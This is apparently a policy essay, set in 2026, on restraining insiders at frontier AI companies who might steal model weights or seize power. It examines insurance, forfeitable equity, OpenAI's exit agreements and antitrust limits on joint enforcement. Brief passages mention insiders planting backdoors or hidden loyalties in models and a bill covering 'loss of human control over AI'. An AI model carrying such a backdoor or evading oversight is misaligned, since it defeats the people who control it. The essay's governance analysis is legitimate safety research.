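Insurers have long sold employee-dishonesty cover, also known as crime or fidelity insurance, which pays an employer for what its own staff steal. If a bookkeeper sends $2 million of the company's money to a private account, the company proves the loss, the insurer pays up to the policy's limit, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from the bookkeeper. Insurers commonly ask whether large payments need two signatures and whether different people make and check them. Cover for a particular employee usually ends once management learns that this person has stolen before, which gives the employer a good reason to keep that employee away from its money.

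This insurance is poorly suited to model weights. Standard American policies cover money, securities and physical property, but generally not computer programs or data. They also pay only for direct losses, not for lost future profits or harm to other people. A company could negotiate a broader policy, but it would have to agree with the insurer on how much it loses when someone copies a file and leaves the original in place.

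Insurance protects a company much less when the wrongdoer runs it. Crime policies normally exclude theft by owners and partners. They may cover theft by a chief executive who is only an employee, but courts can treat someone who controls a company as the company itself. Liability insurance often covers claims over a junior employee's deliberate act, because the act was an accident from the company's point of view. But it excludes harm that the policyholder intends, and a court may count a top executive's intentions as the company's. California law also forbids insurers to pay for a policyholder's own wilful acts.

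These exclusions make sense, because otherwise a chief executive could commit a crime and leave the insurer to pay for it. But they also mean an insurer would probably owe little or nothing after a leader's attempt to seize power, so it has little financial reason to watch for one.

Directors' and officers' insurance, which covers leaders when someone sues them over how they run the company, comes closest to filling this gap. It typically excludes deliberate crimes once a court has established them. Until then it can pay the accused person's lawyers, and it can keep covering innocent colleagues even afterward. Its insurers therefore have some reason to care how leaders behave. But Tom Baker and Sean Griffith showed in a 2006 study, which Trout cites, that these insurers often fail to take steps that could limit corporate misconduct.

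### The market in 2026

Most large insurers are trying to avoid AI risks altogether. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts more than 60 American insurers that asked state regulators in 2026 for permission to exclude AI from business policies. Regulators have approved over 80 percent of such requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Some insurers may never use these exclusions, and AIG has no current plans to. But an insurer that excludes AI has no reason to inspect a company's controls.

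A few specialists are doing the opposite. Armilla sells up to $25 million of cover per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, sells up to $50 million. Beazley, a larger insurer, now asks applicants how they govern their AI. An employee of Trout's company, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, leaves open whether such checks will spread good practice or become box-ticking.

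OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of insurance cover for AI risks. That is less than two days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds. The threat of losing a policy that size would therefore put little pressure on such a company, unless its customers insisted on the cover.

CSIS adds that both companies have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive would do almost nothing to restrain a chief executive, who could replace its managers.

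The next table compares the available cover with two losses. The first is from the attacks of September 11, 2001, which caused about $80 billion of damage. Insurers paid $32.5 billion of that. The second is the hypothetical $5 trillion catastrophe from the section on deterrence.

| Cover | Share of an $80 billion loss | Share of a $5 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million, the largest specialist policy | 0.06% | 0.001% |
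| $300 million, OpenAI's reported cover | 0.4% | 0.006% |
| $20 billion, Trout's ceiling for one company | 25% | 0.4% |
| $1.1 trillion, the spare capital of all American property and casualty insurers | 100% | 22% |

The last row is unrealistic, because that capital also has to cover everyone's houses, cars and factories. The limits are low mainly because thousands of businesses use the same few models. One altered model could produce thousands of claims at once, whereas insurers normally rely on most of their customers not making a claim in any given year.

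### Compulsory cover and state guarantees

Governments could make AI companies buy more insurance. Trout proposes that the few leading developers carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, and that the law forbid them to use captives (insurers they own). Insurers told him they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and he expects them to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. The AI companies would then have to form a mutual, or the government could force insurers to share the risk, as it did with nuclear power.

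Larger policies could give companies more reason to adopt insider controls. The company in the deterrence example, with only $500 million to lose, refused to spend $8 million on controls that would save it $5 million by cutting the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. If that company had $50 million of cover, the controls would also save its insurer $500,000 a year, too little to make them worth buying even if the insurer passed it all on as a discount. With $2 billion of cover, the insurer would save $20 million and could easily offer a large enough discount, provided it could check the controls.

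Such a law would also need clear liability behind it. Weil and Arnold (2025) warn that insurance probably won't work without it, since a company that owes its victims nothing has little to insure against.

A state guarantee would cover losses that insurers could not. The United States has guarantees for nuclear accidents and terrorism, and CSIS wants Congress to prepare one for AI. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) notes that the state often has to step in for losses on a nuclear scale. A guarantee could persuade insurers to sell larger policies, because they would know the most they could lose. But it does not by itself give anyone a reason to inspect a company, and a badly designed guarantee encourages carelessness by moving the cost to taxpayers.

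Neither measure would restrain leaders if policies still excluded their deliberate acts, but the law could require insurers to compensate the victims of those acts. In Britain, compulsory motor insurance generally pays people whom a driver injures on purpose, and the insurer can then claim the money back from the driver. A similar rule for AI would give insurers a strong reason to ask who can overrule the chief executive. If the insurer were a mutual, rival companies would help to choose its board, and they would have good reason to stop a competitor's leader from seizing power.

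Even then, the insurer's strongest penalty would be to cancel the policy, which can be powerful. In 2012, American and European sanctions cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil, and Iran's exports fell sharply because most large ports would not admit uninsured ships. An AI company doesn't need access to ports, and its computers would keep running if it lost its insurer.

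## Pay contracts: deferred equity as a bond for good conduct

An employer can penalise an insider directly by withholding pay, whereas an insurer can penalise only the company. Employees of AI companies receive much of their pay as shares that vest, or become theirs, over several years, and they normally lose any unvested shares if the company dismisses them. Unvested shares therefore work as a bond, a sum that someone forfeits by misbehaving. A large bond might deter an engineer who would be willing to risk a salary.

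### Pay that a dishonest employee loses

In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) asked how a government should pay officials so that they refuse bribes. In their scheme, an official pays a bond on taking the job, receives the interest each year as extra salary, and gets the bond back as a pension unless dismissed for dishonesty. If a bribe is worth $100,000 and the official has a 50 percent chance of getting caught, the bond has to exceed $200,000. At 5 percent interest, a $200,000 bond adds $10,000 a year to the official's salary. The scheme also deals with the last-round problem, because an official in the final year still has the whole bond to lose.

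Few people could pay such a bond in advance. The economist Edward Lazear showed in 1979 how an employer can collect it gradually. As Naked Capitalism's *Edward Lazear* (2021) explains, the firm pays people less than they produce early in their careers and more than they produce later. Someone who always produces $100,000 a year might start on $80,000 and finish on $120,000. By mid-career the firm owes the employee a large sum, which the employee would lose if dismissed for cheating.

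The firm can cheat too, by dismissing people just before their highest-paid years. Concern for its reputation as an employer discourages this. An article from the Cato Institute adds that American laws against age discrimination help hold firms to the bargain, so the state partly supports even this private arrangement.

*A Test of Lazear's Theory of Delayed Payment Contracts* (Hutchens 1987) compared jobs that are easy and hard to supervise. Repetitive jobs were less likely to come with pensions and long tenure. Lazear's theory predicts this because employers don't need a bond from workers they can easily supervise. The result is decent evidence about why employers defer pay, but it doesn't show that deferred pay makes anyone more honest. The economist Lang points out that if bonds had no drawbacks, employers would never monitor staff for shirking. Employers do monitor, so bonds must have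 some drawback, and an AI company should not expect them to replace its access logs.

The choice of what to forfeit also matters. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) examines hostages, meaning things of value that a party hands over to make a promise believable. A good hostage is precious to the giver but nearly worthless to the holder, who might otherwise keep it on a pretext. In Williamson's example, a king who must give a rival one of two daughters he loves equally should send the plainer one. Unvested shares are a poor hostage by this standard, because a company that cancels them can grant them to somebody else.

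### How the bond shrinks

Shares vest when the employee no longer has to keep working to own them. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) describes the usual American schedule, in which a grant vests over four years, with nothing vesting during the first year and a quarter vesting when that year ends. Before a company goes public, it may arrange a tender offer, in which investors buy some of the employees' vested shares for cash.

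The figures in this example are invented and ignore tax. An engineer joins with a grant worth $12 million. The share price doubles by the end of year two, triples by the end of year three and reaches four times its starting level when the company lists. The engineer sells two-thirds of the vested shares in the tender offer. The last column assumes a 50 percent chance that the company would catch a theft and dismiss the engineer.

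| Moment | Cash | Vested shares | Unvested shares | Expected loss from a theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the grant | $0 | $0 | $12 million | $6 million |
| After two years | $0 | $12 million | $12 million | $6 million |
| After a tender offer in year three | $18 million | $9 million | $9 million | $4.5 million |
| After a listing midway through year four | $18 million | $18 million | $6 million | $3 million |
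| After four years, with everything sold | $42 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The thief in earlier examples offered $5 million for the model's weights. This bond is large enough to deter the sale for two years, because the rising share price makes up for the shares that have vested. By the third year it is too small, although the engineer is much richer than before. Many companies top up the bond with new grants.

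Even the first row probably overstates the deterrent, because a rival that doesn't know why the engineer was dismissed might offer a similar grant.

The company could make the bond much stronger by reserving the right to cancel vested shares for serious misconduct. After the listing, the engineer would then have $24 million at stake instead of $6 million, and the expected loss would be $12 million. But once the engineer had sold the shares, the company would have to sue to recover the money.

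### Whether forfeitable pay changes conduct

Banks have tried this on a large scale. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators in many countries made banks delay paying part of their bonuses, and in 2015 Britain began requiring that banks be able to reclaim a bonus for seven years after awarding it. Reclaiming pay that someone has already received is called a clawback.

It is hard to tell whether these rules improved conduct, because supervision tightened at the same time. Researchers at the Bank of England tested bonus caps and clawbacks in a laboratory experiment published in 2018. Participants who faced either one tended to take less risk than those with ordinary bonuses, but the effect weakened when they had to reach a performance target to earn a bonus. This may limit the effect at AI companies in a race, which set their staff many targets.

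Studies of the 2008 financial crisis cast doubt on equity as a bond. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found in 2011 that banks whose chief executives had more of their own wealth tied to the share price did no better in the crisis, and possibly worse. One explanation is that these executives sincerely misjudged the risks, which no bond can prevent. Lucian Bebchuk and two co-authors studied Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008. They found that the banks' top executives took out about $1.4 billion and $1 billion respectively in bonuses and share sales from 2000 to 2008. The executives lost a great deal on the shares they still held, but they had already turned much of the bond into cash.

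American companies that voluntarily adopted clawbacks for false accounts later had to correct their accounts less often, as Lilian Chan and colleagues reported in 2012. But in 2015 the same group found that managers at such companies had switched to other ways of raising reported profits, such as cutting research spending. A clawback that applies only to copying a model's weights might similarly leave an insider free to misuse the model on the company's own computers.

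Boards may also be slow to use the power. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2013 that Wells Fargo staff were opening accounts that customers had not asked for. The board took back about $69 million from the chief executive, John Stumpf, but it started only in September 2016, after regulators had fined the bank and senators had questioned him in public.

*Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct* (Johnsen and Marcus, 2020) applies the theory to American police officers, who were among the people Becker and Stigler had in mind. It also describes state and city pension funds as badly underfunded. Officers who doubt that they will receive their pensions have less reason to avoid misconduct that could forfeit them. Similarly, employees who think their AI company's shares are overpriced have less reason to protect their deferred equity.

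The banking evidence suggests that forfeiture changes some behaviour at the margin, but none of it covers people who stand to gain far more than they could forfeit.

### OpenAI's exit papers

OpenAI's bond covered vested equity, and the company used the threat of forfeiture to stop former employees from criticising it. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed this in May 2024, shortly after several safety researchers had left. In a passage that the programmer Willison quotes, Piper described an exit agreement that forbade former employees ever to criticise OpenAI or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign the agreement, or who broke it, could lose all of their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars.

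Altman apologised the next day. In a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so over an unsigned agreement. He added that he had not known about the provision and should have. According to Vox's follow-up story, which Hasnain excerpts, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon told staff that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

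The follow-up also made the apologies harder to believe. Vox had obtained a letter, signed by Kwon, that told departing employees to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested units. Altman had signed company documents that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took this as a sign that he did know, though it isn't proof, since executives sign long documents they haven't read. In two cases Vox examined, OpenAI had given people only seven days to accept the terms. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from tender offers, which were almost their only way to sell their equity.

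OpenAI backed down within days, telling former employees that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed, and would not enforce the ban on criticism. It also removed the ban from its standard exit papers. One beneficiary was Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left because he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders to handle very advanced AI responsibly. He had refused to sign and expected to lose units worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

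In April 2025, twelve former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One of them, Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic, declared that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of the exit practices (Fortune, 2025).

Publicity and anger among staff changed the policy faster than a court could have, so private pressure did succeed. But the terms had been in place for about five years before anyone outside the company heard of them. OpenAI says it never cancelled any vested shares in that time, but the threat alone gave people a strong reason to keep quiet.

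### Equity terms in 2025 and 2026

Since then, competition for staff has weakened the bond. OpenAI cut the wait before new recruits' first shares vest from twelve months to six in April 2025, and ended it altogether that December. xAI made a similar change, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reported that OpenAI wanted new employees to take risks without fear of losing their jobs before receiving any equity. That may well be good for research, but deferred equity works as a bond by making employees worry about dismissal.

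Employees have also turned a great many shares into cash:

- In October 2025, about 600 OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, according to 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026). About 75 of them reached the limit of $30 million each, and the others averaged $8.3 million. Only people who had held their shares for two years could sell.
- By June 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion, as reported by Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*.
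- In August 2026, OpenAI completed another tender offer of about $7 billion, which valued the company at $852 billion. 李, in *IPO前再套现*, adds that it was open to former employees.

Сарычева reports in *OpenAI выкупила акции сотрудников на $7 млрд* that OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, but that the listing may slip to 2027. Founders traditionally resist large sales of employee shares before a listing because rich employees may lose their drive, according to 36氪. OpenAI allowed them partly because competitors such as Meta were trying to hire its staff. A company that made employees wait longer to sell their shares would have a stronger bond but might lose the employees.

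Anthropic's listing in November moved its staff much further down the table. Compton's *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (2026) put the combined holdings of about 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of roughly $44 million each. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), up to 315 million shares held by directors, officers and current and former staff, but not the founders, could be sold on the first day. Those shares were worth about $26 billion at the offer price of $83.

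Other shares remain subject to lock-ups, temporary bans on selling that end in stages over about a year. A lock-up exposes employees to a fall in the share price, but it isn't a bond, because it doesn't by itself let the company take anything from an employee who breaks the rules.

A $5 million bribe means much less to someone who already has $44 million, so ordinary theft is probably less tempting. But that person can also afford to lose the job, whether for stealing or for reporting a chief executive.

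Rivals can also weaken the bond. Employers often replace the unvested shares that a recruit leaves behind, and People Matters reports that pay packages for AI researchers have reached tens of millions of dollars. A rival could unknowingly reimburse an engineer for shares forfeited for misconduct. British regulators addressed this problem in banking from 2017 by requiring banks that bought out a recruit's old bonus to reduce the buyout if the former employer found misconduct. AI companies could put a similar term in their offers, though competition law limits any agreement among them about hiring.

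### What the law lets a company take

Because California refuses to enforce most non-compete terms, an AI company there also generally can't make employees' shares depend on staying away from competitors. The state's highest court applied that principle in 1965, when it refused to let a company stop paying the pension of a retired employee who had joined a rival. But the same court ruled in 2009 that an employer could keep shares that hadn't vested when an employee left. A bond made of unvested shares is therefore fairly safe legally, but including vested shares is riskier, because California protects earned wages and refuses to enforce contract terms that are really penalties.

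Other places let employers do more to stop staff from joining competitors. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had put some of its British staff on up to a year of paid leave before they could join a competitor.

Since 2023, federal law has required companies listed on American exchanges to claw back executives' performance pay if it was based on accounts that later needed correction. Anthropic is now subject to this rule. The rule doesn't cover breaches of insider controls, but a board could add them to its own clawback policy.

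### Who can seize the hostage

A bond gives power to whoever decides whether an employee has misbehaved. If that person is the chief executive, the employees best placed to expose the chief executive have the most to lose by speaking. The OpenAI episode shows that this can happen at a frontier AI company, and research suggests that it also happens in other industries. Andrew Call and two co-authors found in 2016 that companies granted ordinary employees more stock options while falsifying their accounts. Among those companies, the ones that granted more options were less likely to face a whistleblower.

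Equity can also make staff loyal to a leader without any threat. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, employees were waiting to sell equity in a tender offer that valued the company at about $86 billion, and his removal put the offer in doubt. Many of them surely supported him for other reasons, but the sale gave them a financial reason to want him back.

The best reply is to have an independent trustee hold the shares. The trustee would declare them forfeited only after finding that an insider had broken a written rule, such as the rule against copying weights without a second approver. Criticism of the company would never count as a breach. The forfeited shares could go to a charity that the company doesn't control, which would pass Williamson's test because nobody at the company would gain much from a false accusation. The trustee could also guarantee that anyone who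 reports a leader keeps vesting on schedule during the investigation.

This would remove much of the danger, but the trustee would still depend on the company for evidence. It would need its own access to the logs, and the chief executive should have no say in its appointment or budget. American securities rules already forbid agreements that stop people from reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. This helps whistleblowers whose complaints concern investors, but many complaints about insider controls might not concern them.

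### Founders who control the company

A founder's shares have usually vested long ago, and the founder may be able to replace the directors who would have to enforce a forfeiture. Some leaders have no shares to forfeit. Altman, for example, told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI.

At Anthropic, even an effective bond would leave the founders' control intact. Their majority of the votes comes from a single special share with no claim on profits, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The founders could lose every other share they own and still have those votes. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the purpose of the founders' voting power was to help insulate them from outside shareholders, who might otherwise push the company to neglect safety for profit. But that voting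 power also insulates them from shareholders who object to a breach of insider controls.

The votes themselves would make a better hostage. Anthropic's charter could cancel the special share if an independent body found that a founder had evaded the controls. This would meet Williamson's test almost perfectly, because the founders value the share highly and nobody else could use it once it was cancelled. The independent trust that elects most of Anthropic's board is the obvious candidate to make that finding, but the founders can overrule it with the employees' help. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

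Such a bond could deter a founder from ordinary abuses, like demanding unmonitored access for convenience. It would be a much weaker deterrent if the founder expected to gain decisive power, because the penalty can't exceed the value of the pledged equity. Founders would also have to agree to the bond, and investors who have already bought shares without one have little left to bargain with.

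## Antitrust law: what competing AI companies may enforce together

An AI company can cancel a dishonest engineer's unvested shares on its own, but a rival may hire the engineer and replace the lost shares with its own. A company that pays for strong insider controls can also fall behind one that doesn't. The companies could address both problems by agreeing on common rules and punishing anyone who breaks them. But agreements between competitors can violate American antitrust law, and some are crimes.

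### What section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. Section 1 also requires an agreement, so a company that decides by itself not to hire a suspected thief does not violate it. The company could violate it by promising its rivals not to hire that person.

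Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering the reasons for them. The usual examples are agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. The plaintiff first has to show substantial harm to competition. The companies can reply that the agreement also helps competition, for instance by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

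People who lose money because of an illegal agreement can sue for three times their loss (treble damages), plus their lawyers' fees. They can collect the full amount from any one of the companies, which can't make the others pay a share. Suppose several AI companies illegally agree to shut out an engineer, who then earns $2 million a year less for five years. The engineer loses $10 million, so any one of the companies might have to pay $30 million. The Justice Department can also prosecute, and executives who organise such an agreement can go to prison for up to ten years.

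### Three Supreme Court cases on private rules

*Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941) concerned a private enforcement system that worked rather well. The Guild's members designed women's clothes, and to stop other manufacturers from copying their designs, they refused to sell to any shop that stocked copies. About 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate. The Guild sent shoppers to inspect stores, ran its own trial and appeal tribunals, audited its members' books and fined members who sold to a blacklisted shop. A boycott hurt shops because the Guild's members made more than 60 percent of the more expensive dresses.

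The Supreme Court held that the Guild's conduct was illegal. It objected that the Guild had set itself up as an "extra-governmental agency" with its own courts and had tried to destroy a kind of competition. The Guild argued that copying was wrongful, but the Court replied that competitors could not combine to punish copying themselves, even if state law forbade it. An AI industry body could not count on a more favorable ruling just because the people it punished had committed theft.

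In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The association argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (quoted in Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Congress had decided that competition is good, so an industry can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition in its own field is too dangerous.

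Some safety rules can still be legal, because the Court accepted that professional rules can promote competition. If customers can't tell whether an AI company guards its model's weights, a common standard could help them compare suppliers, which is a valid benefit under the rule of reason. Protecting the public from a coup is a much better reason for the same standard, but it is harder to use in court because it has little to do with competition.

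*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) deals with expulsion. About 100 office-supply shops in the Pacific Northwest jointly owned a wholesaler that shared its profits with them. They expelled one member without an explanation or a hearing. The Court held that this was not illegal per se, because the expelled shop could still compete. It might have ruled differently if the group had market power or controlled something that a competitor needed.

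Under this test, the more a competitor needs what a penalty takes away, the more likely a court is to condemn the penalty. This is a problem for private enforcement because a penalty has to hurt to deter. New York's diamond dealers, for example, fear expulsion from their club because its members handle most of the rough diamonds entering the country.

### Sharing warnings about insider attacks

Suppose an engineer steals a model's weights by copying the file in thousands of small pieces, none of which sets off an alert. The company tells its rivals how the theft worked, and they adjust their own alerts. Sharing this information does not restrain anyone's trade and makes every company's product safer to buy, so it would very probably pass the rule of reason.

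The main danger is that a company warning its competitors about a theft may also reveal what it is training, when it plans to release it or what it pays its engineers. Competitors could use such details to coordinate their prices or releases. Companies can reduce this risk by sending warnings through a neutral body, as members of the Frontier Model Forum can, and by deciding separately how to respond.

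Federal law already explicitly protects some warnings. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange information about cyber threats, including ways to defeat a security control, without breaking antitrust law. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the Act does not cover the newer risks from AI. That is probably right about many of them, but the theft in this example fits the Act fairly well because copying a file without permission is an old kind of computer crime. The Act less clearly covers warnings about a hidden loyalty that an insider trains into a model.

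The Act also requires companies to remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. A company can easily describe how the theft worked without naming the engineer who did it. Another employer would most want to know the name, but sharing it carries more legal risk.

This protection may not last. The Act's original ten-year term ended in September 2025, and a stopgap measure keeps it in force only until December 11, 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the Act to 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, November 2026).

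### A common access-control standard with fines

The companies could go further and agree that each will require two people to approve any access to the weights, keep logs that no administrator can alter, and pay a fine for each failure. Industries often set technical standards together, and courts normally judge these standards under the rule of reason.

A plaintiff might call the standard an agreement to limit output. Insider controls can slow a company's research, by 5 percent in an earlier example, so customers would get each new model a little later if every company adopted them. This argument would probably fail if the delay were only a side effect of better security, but it would be much stronger if the companies' emails showed that they welcomed the delay.

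The fines would differ from the Fashion Guild's, which punished members for selling to blacklisted shops and so enforced a boycott. A fine for a missing log would hold a company to its own promise without excluding anyone. The companies would still need to design the fines carefully and make sure that the standard didn't favour some of them, for example by requiring equipment that only the richest could afford.

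AI companies might lower the antitrust risk of enforcing access controls together if each signed a separate contract with the same auditor. Felstead discusses this arrangement for a different purpose. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that AI companies pause work on a kind of model if one company's version fails a safety test, and in one form of their scheme the shared auditor runs the tests and decides when to pause. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a direct agreement between competitors, but still risky, since one company's failure would stop another's work. Enforcing access controls this way avoids that problem, because OpenAI could keep working if the auditor fined Anthropic for a missing log.

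Companies can reduce their antitrust risk further under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead 2026) explains that qualifying joint ventures are judged under the rule of reason and pay only actual damages instead of treble damages. The Act does not protect agreements to restrict output. According to Just Security, the Act's notification procedure is of little use to researchers who need to cooperate quickly and informally. This matters less for a standard for access controls, which can wait a few months and has to be formal anyway.

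A fine may mean little to a company in a close race, so the other members might want to expel it. Losing its seat at the Frontier Model Forum would probably not stop it from competing, so under *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* the expulsion would be fairly safe legally. But if every bank demanded a certificate that only the industry body could issue, expulsion could cost the company its business customers, and a court would examine much more closely whether the body had treated a competitor fairly.

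The most powerful penalty would be a joint refusal to deal, an agreement among chip makers, cloud providers and other AI companies to cut off a company whose chief executive ignored the rules. This looks a lot like the boycott in *Fashion Originators' Guild*. Each supplier may usually decide on its own to cut off the company, but it will hesitate to give up the sales unless it is sure the others will do the same.

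### A shared list of people not to employ

The riskiest arrangement is a list of dismissed insiders whom the companies agree not to hire. Employers compete for workers, so an agreement not to hire someone restrains that competition.

In 2010, the Justice Department accused Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar of agreeing not to approach one another's employees. This was milder than a blacklist because the employees could still apply for jobs at the other companies. The companies settled with the government, and Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel later paid $415 million to settle a class action for about 64,000 employees.

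Since 2016, federal agencies have treated agreements not to hire or recruit as crimes if they don't serve a legitimate joint project. Convictions have been hard to get. In 2022, a jury acquitted the dialysis company DaVita and its former chief executive. Courts apply the rule of reason to a hiring restriction that is reasonably necessary to a genuine collaboration. AI companies could argue that a list limited to proven thieves is necessary to protect shared secrets, but the plaintiff would reply that each company could achieve the same thing less restrictively by checking references.

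The older case *Anderson v. Shipowners Association* (1926) is even closer. Shipowners on the Pacific coast made sailors register with a central office and hired only through it. The Supreme Court held that a sailor could challenge this under the Sherman Act because the owners had given up their freedom to choose whom to hire.

The companies could probably still share facts. In 1925, the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to exchange information about customers who didn't pay, since each maker remained free to sell to them. An AI company could answer a rival's question about why an engineer left. The rival could then decide for itself whether to hire the engineer, like the traders who consulted Milgrom and colleagues' medieval judge, though some rivals might do so despite what they learned.

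California also makes it a crime to keep a former employee out of work by misrepresentation. An employer may truthfully explain a dismissal when asked, but state law treats volunteering the reason as evidence of an offence. A list sent automatically to every company would therefore be legally risky even if every entry were true. This restriction is a useful protection for employees, because a chief executive could otherwise put a whistleblower on the list.

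### The missing guidelines and the bill of July 2026

Companies now have less guidance on these questions than they once did. In 2000, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share the enforcement of antitrust law, published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, including "safety zones" for agreements that were unlikely to raise antitrust problems. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 as out of date and did not replace them. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, dissented from the withdrawal.

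In February 2026, the agencies asked the public what new guidelines should contain. Several respondents asked the agencies to protect cooperation on AI safety. According to Just Security, the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security risks by August.

On July 23, Democrats and Republicans in both chambers of Congress proposed an antitrust exemption in the Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) and a House bill of the same name. The sponsors are mainly concerned about outsiders. According to a one-page summary from Senator Schiff's office (2026), developers are often the first to notice foreign companies "distilling" their models (training a new model on an existing one's answers), but legal uncertainty discourages them from responding together.

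The bill covers some of what insiders might do, though it never uses the word "insider". Its definition of unauthorised access includes copying weights and planting a backdoor in a model. Such access counts only if it benefits China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or creates a substantial risk of a listed danger, such as help with making weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure or a loss of human control over AI. The table applies these definitions to five cases.

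| What the insider does | Would the bill let companies cooperate against it? |
|---|---|
| Copies the weights for the Chinese government | Yes |
| Copies the weights for an American rival | Only if the copying creates a substantial risk of a listed danger |
| Plants a backdoor in a model that runs a power grid | Probably |
| Steals customers' personal data | Probably not, though the 2015 Act may help |
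| Orders unlogged use of an internal model, as chief executive | Doubtful, because the company may have authorised it |

The last case could qualify if the unlogged use substantially weakened an auditor's or regulator's ability to oversee the model. But the companies would have to prove that their purpose was almost entirely to reduce that risk, and they are unlikely to cooperate against a rival's leader without also considering their competitive advantage.

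The bill would protect companies that share good-faith warnings about covered risks. It would also protect agreements that reduce those risks by limiting the use or development of AI, if the companies notify the Justice Department first. A common access-control standard might qualify because a two-person rule limits the use of a model, although the bill does not mention fines. A blacklist almost certainly would not qualify, because it limits people's employment rather than the use of AI, and the clause on sharing information expressly does not permit boycotts.

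The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to make the risks worse. A shared standard could do this if it gave every company the same weakness, because an insider who learned to beat one company's controls could then beat them all.

Neither bill had passed by late August. At that time, the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2026) listed no action on the House version since its referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced.

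### The companies' request for an exemption

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down together. He wrote that the government should mediate or "at least enable" the discussions by issuing a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Sam Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption.

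The request concerns the pace of AI development, not insiders. But slower development would reduce the pressure on companies to skimp on insider controls, and a waiver for conversations about safety might also cover conversations about security.

The first government response was skeptical. Ferguson said three days later that if companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off". He feared that new rules would keep competitors out while the exemption let the existing companies work together. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Another senior American official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition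 Mitigates Risk*).

By October, the administration's position had hardened. The companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the administration dismissed the attempt as "moat-digging", business slang for building protection against competitors. In April, the administration had promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, so it may support cooperation against foreign theft but not a general slowdown. If so, an exemption covering warnings about stolen weights would still be possible.

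### Buist v. Anthropic

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, and ask for treble damages and an order to stop.

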